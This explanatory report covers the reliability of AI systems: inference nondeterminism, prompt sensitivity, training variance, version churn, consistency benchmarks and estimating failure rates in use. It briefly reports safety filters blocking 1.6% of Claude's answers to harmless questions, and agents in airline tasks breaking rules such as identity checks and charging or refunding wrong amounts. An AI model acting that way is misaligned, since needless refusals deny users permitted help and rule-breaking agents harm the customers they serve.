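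Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, separated the effect of caching from batch effects by sending one request at a time at temperature 0. Small open models worked through 80 multi-step tasks that required tools. With caching off, a second run reproduced the first exactly, down to the probability of every token, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. With caching on, the models often took a different course. Qwen2.5-7B did so on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, is a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware.

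Patodiya found that quantization created few extra near-ties, with only about 1.2 times as many in the 3-bit version as in the 16-bit one. But caching moved the gap between the top two tokens 4.9 times as far in the 3-bit version. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers, which kept their rounded values but let the ordinary 16-bit calculations process them. On the same tasks in the same orders, the share that took a different course fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the extra variation therefore came from the way the serving program, llama.cpp, calculates with quantized weights, and other programs may behave differently.

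These percentages compare answers computed with and without the cache, so they aren't the chance that a rerun will differ. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached answers were also fully repeatable. On a real server, though, the cache depends on what the server has already processed. Llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations. With this cache at its default setting, the agent acted differently on 31 of 80 tasks when they were repeated, compared with one of 80 when the cache was off.

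Caching made individual answers less repeatable but had no detectable effect on average accuracy. The best evidence comes from school maths problems, because the agents solved too few tasks for Patodiya to tell whether caching affected their success. In 20 of 1,300 comparisons, only one of the cached and uncached answers was right. It was the cached answer in 13 of these and the uncached answer in seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

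Moving a model to another type of chip also changes the arithmetic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. A 32-bit method designed by Yuan and colleagues makes the differences so small that they rarely change a token, but even with this method, none of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. Cooper and colleagues then wrote their own routines, which add the numbers in the same order on every chip, and all seven gave identical results.

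A defective chip can also give a wrong result without any error message. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues at Google (2021) reported finding a few processor cores with this fault per several thousand machines.

### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes each calculation add its numbers in the same order, however many requests are in the batch. With this fix, which engineers call batch invariance, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. It slows the server because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch size. A job of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a version that improved one component. Soon afterwards, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for its own version and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

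The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has since shrunk considerably. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast routines already give the same result whatever the batch size, and that results vary when the serving program switches between routines as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes only the values that control this switching. Once tuned for the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program.

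*BlockLock* (2026) reports an even smaller overhead of 0.5–0.8%, but for short outputs in batches of four and relative to a simpler way of serving models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into the software for its own model and describes the overhead as "minimal" in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Speed is therefore a much weaker reason to accept varying outputs than it was in 2025. Operators still often have to enable repeatability themselves. For example, vLLM's documentation has instructions for switching on its *batch invariance* mode and a list of the chips that support it. People who use a model through another company's service depend on that company to enable repeatability.

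Even a repeatable system guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. It resolves each near-tie the same way every time, but a small change in the prompt can reverse the result.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

Sometimes the prompt changes without the user's knowledge. The standard template for Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta, inserts the current date into the hidden instructions that come before the user's message. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs where there would otherwise have been none. They had to hold the date constant before they could study the effect of the hardware.

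More often, people just phrase the same request differently. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measured how much this matters when a language model sorts texts into categories. They had language models write 30 versions of the instructions with the same meaning and recorded the category that each version produced for each text. If p_c is the share of versions that lead to category c, and C is the number of categories, then the sensitivity for that text is

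S = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C

The score is 0 when every version gives the same category and 1 when the results are spread evenly across all the categories. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so developers can find unstable inputs before anyone has labeled them.

One of the tasks Errica and colleagues used was to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a description. For a question about when the airship Hindenburg crashed, Llama 3 chose the correct category, "Number", with only 17 of the 30 versions. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates. The researchers then added a sentence saying that questions about dates belong under "Number". With this addition, Llama 3 classified the Hindenburg question correctly with 29 of the 30 versions, and the question's sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08. Across all ten questions, the number of correct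 results rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. The original instructions had not said where dates belong, and a person might have hesitated too, so at least some sensitivity to wording is a sign that the task is unclear.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Researchers had often graded answers by searching for a fixed format or, for multiple-choice questions, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Graded this way, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

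Patodiya had the same problem while studying caches. The first automatic grader marked between 13% and 37% of the maths answers wrong only because of their format. This made caching appear to switch about four times as many answers between right and wrong as it actually did.

Some sensitivity remains even with better grading. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and on a set of very hard science questions this share was 48%. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant when the template changes, because the model loses about as many correct answers as it gains.

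Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that wording matters little. That seems fair for ranking models by their average scores, but it is less reassuring for a user who asks one question in one wording, which is closer to what Errica and colleagues studied. Both groups used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

### Training the same network twice

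Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order. If the examples are images, it often also alters them at random, for instance by cropping them. Two engineers who use the same data and code but different random seeds will get different networks, usually with almost the same accuracy.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Suppose each gets 95% of inputs right. If they fail on the same 5%, there is no input that exactly one of them gets wrong. If they never fail on the same input, exactly one is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the figure is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The accuracy scores don't show which case applies.

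In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored almost identically on the usual test set, but their scores varied far more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones. Similarly, classifiers for an eye disease performed equally well on familiar types of image, but their performance differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

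D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score together don't determine which of many possible networks training will produce. Some of those networks may rely on fine texture and others on overall shape, and a test set where both methods work won't reveal which one a network uses. This is the problem behind Duede's warning, in the previous section, that a good record can mislead.

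Fixing the seed removes only part of the variation. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained six kinds of network repeatedly without deliberately changing anything. Accuracy differed by up to 10.8 points between runs, even after they excluded the weakest results. When they fixed the seeds, differences in how the software carried out the calculations still changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 points, and accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4 points. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 84% were unaware or unsure that the software could cause any variation.

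During training, the order in which cores finish matters. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some training calculations, unlike those that produce answers, have cores add to a shared total as they finish. DeepSeek's engineers gave each core its own total and then combined the totals in a fixed order. LMSYS and its partners also made two separate training runs produce identical results. So engineers can now repeat a training run exactly, which helps them find bugs but doesn't show that the seed they chose was a good one.

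Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argues that most of the variation between training runs is harmless. If every trained network got 90% of all possible images right, and the other 10% were toss-ups that each network got right half the time, every network would have a true accuracy of 95%. Their scores on a test set of 10,000 images would still differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, because some networks would happen to get more of the 1,000 toss-ups right. An engineer who trained 100 networks and kept the one with the best score would have a network no more accurate than the rest. Jordan found a similar pattern after repeated training on two standard image collections, where test-set scores varied noticeably but accuracy on the whole population of similar images hardly varied.

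Jordan also argues that some variation is unavoidable if a group of networks is well calibrated as a whole. In such a group, about 70% of the images that 70% of the networks label "cat" really are cats. But the other 30% of the networks give each of those images a different label. If all the networks always gave the same label, the group could be calibrated in this sense only if they never made a mistake.

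This is a good reason not to read much into small differences in test scores. But the variation is "harmless" only on average. In the imaginary example, any two networks split on 5% of images, with one right and the other wrong, so a patient whose scan is one of these could get a different diagnosis only because the hospital's supplier used another seed. Jordan's main result also concerns images like those in the training data, while D'Amour and colleagues found the large differences on unfamiliar ones.

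Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured how many people the choice of model could affect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In one example, they used American court data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and looked for models whose accuracy was within 1% of the best one. One such model gave the opposite prediction from the best model for more than 17% of the defendants. Across all the models within this margin, the predictions for 44% of the defendants depended on the choice of model. These were simple linear models, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

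### Replacing one version with another

Developers usually retrain a model to improve it. *Launch and Iterate* (Milani Fard et al., 2016) studies churn, the share of individual predictions that change when a new version replaces an old one. Any improvement requires some churn. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, at least 1% of the predictions have to change. But if the new version corrects all of the old errors and makes new ones on another 4% of inputs, 9% of the predictions change for the same one-point gain. The paper calls the excess unnecessary churn and proposes training methods that reduce it. The excess can outweigh the improvement for people who have learned where the old version fails, like the doctors in the previous section.

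An update to a language model can change the style and format of its answers as well as their content. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran successfully without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

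In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed the finding that GPT-4 had become worse at writing code. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which chat windows use to display code. Chen and colleagues ran the whole output, marks included, so even correct programs failed. When they later removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

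The first version of the prime number test contained only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would seem to have lost nearly all its ability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the June score of 51% is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time on an even mix of primes and composites.

The criticism shows that the tests were poor evidence of lost ability, but GPT-4's behaviour did change. A company whose software ran GPT-4's programs automatically would have found in June that most of them no longer worked, even though the code inside the formatting marks was correct.

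Testers also have to separate the effects of an update from other causes of variation. Patodiya points out that when people compare two models on a shared server at different times, the results can also depend on what else the server processed in between. Patodiya recommends recording the serving program, its version, the number format and the cache settings with every result. Testers can also run each prompt several times on both versions to check whether the difference between versions is larger than the variation between runs of the same version.

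## How consistent are current models?

On easy questions, the best current models give the right answer nearly every time, even when people repeat the question or change its details. Cheaper models do much worse, and agents often fail on one run at a task they completed on another. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on each task five times, and Kelly and colleagues gave language models simple prompts six times each.

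### Agents that repeat a task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require searching the web, handling files and working through several steps to reach an answer. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

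Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove deliberate randomness. They also had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Their measure of outcome consistency averages the score from the first section over all T tasks, where p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task t:

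C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task the agent completes in four of five runs scores only 0.36, while a task it fails every time scores 1. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate and make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same outcome by chance.

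Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely detectable on GAIA, perhaps because an agent with a fixed set of booking tools has fewer ways to go wrong than one searching the open web. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Their computation use also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

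Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording the task hurt their performance more, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may run an entirely different search. Newer models broke fewer safety rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. The formula may also be partly responsible, because it counts repeated failure as consistent. A small model that always succeeds on two tasks out of ten and always fails on the other eight scores 1. A larger model that always succeeds on six tasks, and succeeds four times out of five on the rest, scores only 0.74, even if it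 is at least as good on every task. The researchers found a similar pattern in GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

The same problem makes the slow progress in consistency harder to interpret. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds on four runs out of five has improved, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat even if agents complete more tasks on every run. This doesn't explain the whole result, however. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same experiments, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, and a task that an agent always fails adds nothing to that gap.

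The researchers acknowledge several limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations, and its judgments may be unreliable. The choice of metrics and the method of separating reliability from accuracy are both partly subjective. Testing at a temperature of 0 may also make agents look more reliable than they would be if their builders needed a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

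### Whether models signal their mistakes

Inconsistency in agents would be less of a problem if their stated confidence showed which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident on GAIA, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench.

But calibration alone doesn't show a user which results to check. For that, an agent has to state higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination, and found that it had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, a user who discarded the least confident results would usually have done no better than one who discarded results at random. Only the confidence scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped, and only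 modestly.

A model can also signal a likely mistake by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The firm uses the test to measure how often models guess. At launch, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

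The firm revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, on the questions it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has one of the two lowest rates, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions on the test.

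A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, which means that even the most accurate model on the test gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. Fable might suit users who can check its answers, but others may be better off with a model that declines more often.

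### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted questions so easy that failing them would look absurd. They started from elementary model mistakes that people had shared on social media and identified 23 skills involved, such as counting objects or tracking something as it moves. They then wrote new prompts for each skill and kept only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts.

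The researchers expanded each prompt into a family by writing variants that need the same skill but change the names, the layout or other details. In one family, which shows phrases in coloured letters, one prompt asks for the colour of the second letter in every word and another asks for the colours of all the vowels. The correct answers differ, so these families test robustness as well as consistency. The researchers again kept only variants that had caused at least one failure, this time among seven models.

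This left 315 families. Four people tried each family's first prompt using only pen and paper, and got 80.3% of the answers right. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the first prompt, and 115 more because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They cut the remaining families to four prompts each, leaving 544 prompts in 136 families. The four people had answered 90.8% of the remaining first prompts correctly, but this figure could not have been below 75%, because at least three of them had solved each one.

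Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The table gives results, in per cent, for nine of them at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
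| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The last column shows the probability that a model answers correctly all 16 times, with four tries at each prompt in a family. The margin of error is 4 to 8 points. Small differences on one try become large over 16. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points over 16. Safety filters account for about 4 of those 29.4 points because they blocked 1.6% of Claude's answers to these harmless questions.

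Requiring 16 successes lowers the models' scores less than one might expect. GPT-6.2 Sol is right 97.3% of the time on one try. If each try had the same independent chance of success, it would get all 16 right about 65% of the time (0.973^16). It actually does so 86.9% of the time, because its failures cluster on particular prompts. When four failures fall on the same prompt, only one family misses the requirement, instead of the four that usually would if the failures were scattered at random.

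In the table, Sol answers 95.8% of prompts correctly on all four tries, compared with the 90% expected if the tries were independent. If the four prompts in a family were also independent of each other, Sol would get every try right in 84% of families (0.958⁴). Most of the gap between the 65% expected from fully independent tries and the observed 86.9% therefore comes from repeated failures on the same prompt. The last 3 points or so come from difficult prompts falling in the same family.

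On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs and half from prompts it failed only sometimes, but individual models differ a great deal. Subtracting the fourth column from the third gives the chance that four tries at one prompt will include both right and wrong answers. This is 24.5% for GPT-6 Luna and 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves almost exactly like classifier A in the first section, failing on the same few inputs every time.

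These failures seldom mean that a model lacks the skill altogether. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six runs. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one.

### Which easy questions still cause trouble

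Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to errors in visual perception. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were close, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list.

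The 73% is less striking given that 58% of the prompts include an image. Comparing families with and without images is more useful. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of families with images.

Extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. Users can set the reasoning effort of many models to low or high, which affects how much text the model generates for itself before it answers. Raising the effort from low to high took Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Presumably, thinking longer about an image helps little if the model has misread it. Across all families, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 32.3 points from more effort, while Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing.

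People and models find different questions hard. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%, compared with the models' average of 98%) and best on the visual ones (84%, compared with 83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the order of difficulty was exactly reversed. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

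This comparison is rough because the people answered the first prompts of all 315 original families, while the models answered only those of the final 136. It covers how the categories rank in difficulty, not the overall ability of people and models. But for the five models used to choose the first prompts, the broad types of task ranked in the same order of difficulty across all 315 families. A user who relies on their own sense of difficulty would therefore often misjudge which answers to check, going over a logic puzzle carefully but accepting a count of the keys on a ring.

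### How the choice of questions affects the scores

The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier test model had gotten wrong, so the exam scores don't show how often current models fail on everyday questions. Failures on those questions should be rarer, but how much rarer is unknown. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they didn't choose prompts because those models had failed them.

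The selection may also have influenced the ranking. The researchers chose variants using three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would give OpenAI's models an advantage, because fewer prompts would have been chosen for failures like theirs.

The human volunteers didn't answer any prompt repeatedly or try the variants, so it is also unclear how a person would do on the full test. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people might do better or worse, but the exam doesn't show that they would get every answer right more often than the models.

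Mistakes in the answer key can distort results in either direction. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) examines how such mistakes hide real failures. Researchers usually retire a benchmark once the best models score 90% or 95%, because they assume that most of the remaining errors are faults in the questions. As a result, nobody finds out whether the models can get every question right, which is what a user who wants reliability needs to know.

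Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or impossible. One maths problem, for example, mentioned ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They removed 352 of 600 questions about photographs. This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

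In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. On most of the corrected benchmarks, however, no model got everything right. When asked about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", most models wrongly said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. These were the leading models of January 2025, so newer models may not make these mistakes, but a 95% score on an uncorrected benchmark would not reveal new ones.

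Statistics can reduce the work of checking a benchmark for flawed questions. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns in how models answer them and sends those questions to human experts. At best, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models become more consistent, because a prompt with a wrong key looks the same as one the model always fails. GPT-6.2 Astra failed every attempt on only about a dozen of the exam's 544 prompts, so a few wrong keys could account for a good part of its remaining errors. When Kelly and colleagues had another model review the failures, it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. But that is an average over all 18 models, and most of the wrong answers came from the weaker ones.

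### Will better models make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to two objections to measuring reliability separately. One is that people don't always want reliability. Variety is welcome in creative work, an agent that varies its approach may find a way around an unexpected obstacle, and training for consistency could discourage a model from exploring new strategies. They reply that users can weight each dimension differently or leave it out. This is sensible, but two organisations could then rank the same agents differently, so the overall score is only a starting point.

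The other objection is that models will become reliable without separate effort once they are capable enough. As the first section explained, the researchers accept this only for a model with perfect accuracy. They add that people design harder benchmarks as models improve, so models probably won't score perfectly on realistic tasks for the foreseeable future.

Kelly and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Ranking the 18 models by their accuracy on one try gives almost the same order as ranking them by 16 tries, with only two pairs of adjacent models swapping places. Someone who wants the most reliable model for easy questions could therefore choose by accuracy and lose little. Consistency has also improved quickly along with accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, got all 16 answers right in 54.2% of families, compared with 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Between the two models,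 the chance of a mixed result over four tries fell from 9.6% to 2.6%.

Accuracy is much less useful than consistency for deciding whether a model is good enough. A model that scores 97.3% on one try could get all 16 answers right 65% of the time or 97% of the time, depending on how its failures are distributed.

It is also uncertain whether agents have improved as much as models answering single questions. The newest OpenAI model in the agent tests was GPT-5.5. In the exam, GPT-5.5 got all 16 answers right in 51.7% of families, against 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though GPT-5.5's score is probably somewhat low because it was one of the models the researchers used to choose the prompts. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found may therefore not hold for agents built on newer models, which they did not test.

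## How can engineers estimate how often a classifier will fail in use?

Someone deciding whether to install a classifier needs to know the probability that it will misclassify the next input it receives in use. A test score is a different number, the share of a fixed set of inputs that the classifier got right. Reliability engineers have estimated failure probabilities for machines and ordinary software for decades, and their methods also work for neural networks, within limits. Engineers can use them to support a claim that a classifier fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, as long as they know what inputs to expect, but they can't realistically support a claim of one failure in a billion.

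### What carries over from older software

It is natural to speak of the probability that a machine part will fail within a year because parts wear out, but software doesn't. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that a program's faults are present from the start, and that its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. The same is true of a trained image classifier, which gives nearly the same output for the same image every time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates an assessor's uncertainty about which inputs make the software fail from uncertainty about which inputs will turn up.

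Engineers can borrow a measure used for safety equipment, the probability of failure on demand. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so its engineers estimate the chance that it won't work when needed. For a classifier, each image counts as a demand, so the measure is the probability that the classifier mislabels an image.

Engineers can also borrow the idea of an operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input occurring in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) remark in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently.

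Some older methods of checking software don't work for neural networks. A reviewer can compare an ordinary program line by line with a written specification of what it should do. But nobody has written a specification of which arrangements of pixels show a Samoyed, and a single weight in a network has no meaning that a reviewer could check. Engineers can only compare the network's answers with labels, which are sometimes wrong.

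Safety margins are also harder to build into digital systems than into physical structures. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that digital systems lack this continuity, so success under harsh conditions doesn't guarantee success under mild ones. A classifier that labels a blurred photograph correctly may still mislabel a sharp one.

Counting faults doesn't give a failure rate either. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao describes, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

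Testers who want to find faults should therefore look for hard and unusual inputs, while those who want to estimate a failure rate need inputs in the same proportions as users will supply them. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and estimation to the driving test. The exam of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues built, described in the previous section, is closer to fault-finding because they kept only prompts that had already made some model fail.

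*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) outlines a way to search for errors mainly among inputs that users are likely to supply, so that testers don't waste effort on errors that users would almost never encounter.

### One classifier, two failure rates

Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure rate in use is

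λ = Σ P(x) e(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. If the system's answers vary between runs, e(x) is the probability of a wrong answer, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It misreads 1% of the images that staff take in a radiology room and 8% of those they take at the bedside with a portable machine. Two hospitals install the same classifier. (The numbers are invented.)

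| | Radiology room | Bedside | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 1% | 8% | |
| Share of images at an outpatient clinic | 95% | 5% | 1.35% |
| Share of images in an intensive care unit | 20% | 80% | 6.6% |

The classifier would make nearly five times as many errors per 1,000 images in the intensive care unit. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of image would give an error rate of 4.5%, which is wrong for both hospitals.

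The formula also shows that classifier B from the first section, whose errors are random, has a failure rate of 5% at every site. A's rate depends on how often its problem inputs turn up. Where they are common, A could fail far more often than B, and where they never occur, it wouldn't fail at all.

The same calculation works for language models. As Zhao recounts, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. With four easier questions for every harder one, the model would be right 84% of the time, and with the proportions reversed, 62%.

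Often nobody knows the exact mix of inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates failure rates for teams of language-model agents, therefore replaces each input type's share with a range. It follows a statistical model whose standard form puts the share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s) when m of M logged inputs were of that type. A larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With s = 2, if one of the ten X-rays in a hospital's log is a bedside image, the bedside share is between 8% and 25%, and the classifier's failure rate is between 1.6% and 2.8%. With 100 bedside images in a log of 1,000, the range for the share shrinks to between 10.0% and 10.2%.

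### Building the estimate cell by cell

The X-ray calculation needs an error rate for each type of input. Zhao and colleagues, whose 2021 paper was the source for the idea of astuteness in the first section, developed a method for computing the whole sum from an ordinary labelled data set. They demonstrate it on a problem from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and the classifier must assign the point to a class. The method has four steps.

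1. *Divide the square into cells small enough to hold only one true label.* The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues make the cells 0.004 wide. That gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. *Estimate each cell's probability in use.* They place a smooth bump over every data point and add up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The sum is high where data points are crowded. Its height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's probability.
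3. *Estimate each cell's error rate.* They draw random points from the cell, run the classifier on them and count how many answers differ from the cell's true label. That label comes from the data points in the cell. If there are none, they use the classifier's own most common answer there. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they count every answer in it as wrong.
4. *Multiply and add.* Each cell's error rate is multiplied by its probability, and the sum is the estimated failure rate. The uncertainties of the separate estimates combine into a variance V, and the upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96√V, at 97.5% confidence.

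Zhao and colleagues also tried a simplified version on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error over cells, unweighted | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the square, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, which runs through the middle. Most cells are far from the border, so the unweighted average is very low. But the data points are concentrated in the middle, so weighting the cells by use raises the estimate to 0.49%.

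The estimate is still well below the test error of 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is robust, but the method's third step may also lower the estimate. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method takes that answer as the true label and records no errors.

The published upper bound for the square is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound fits the formula only if the figure the paper lists as a variance is a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

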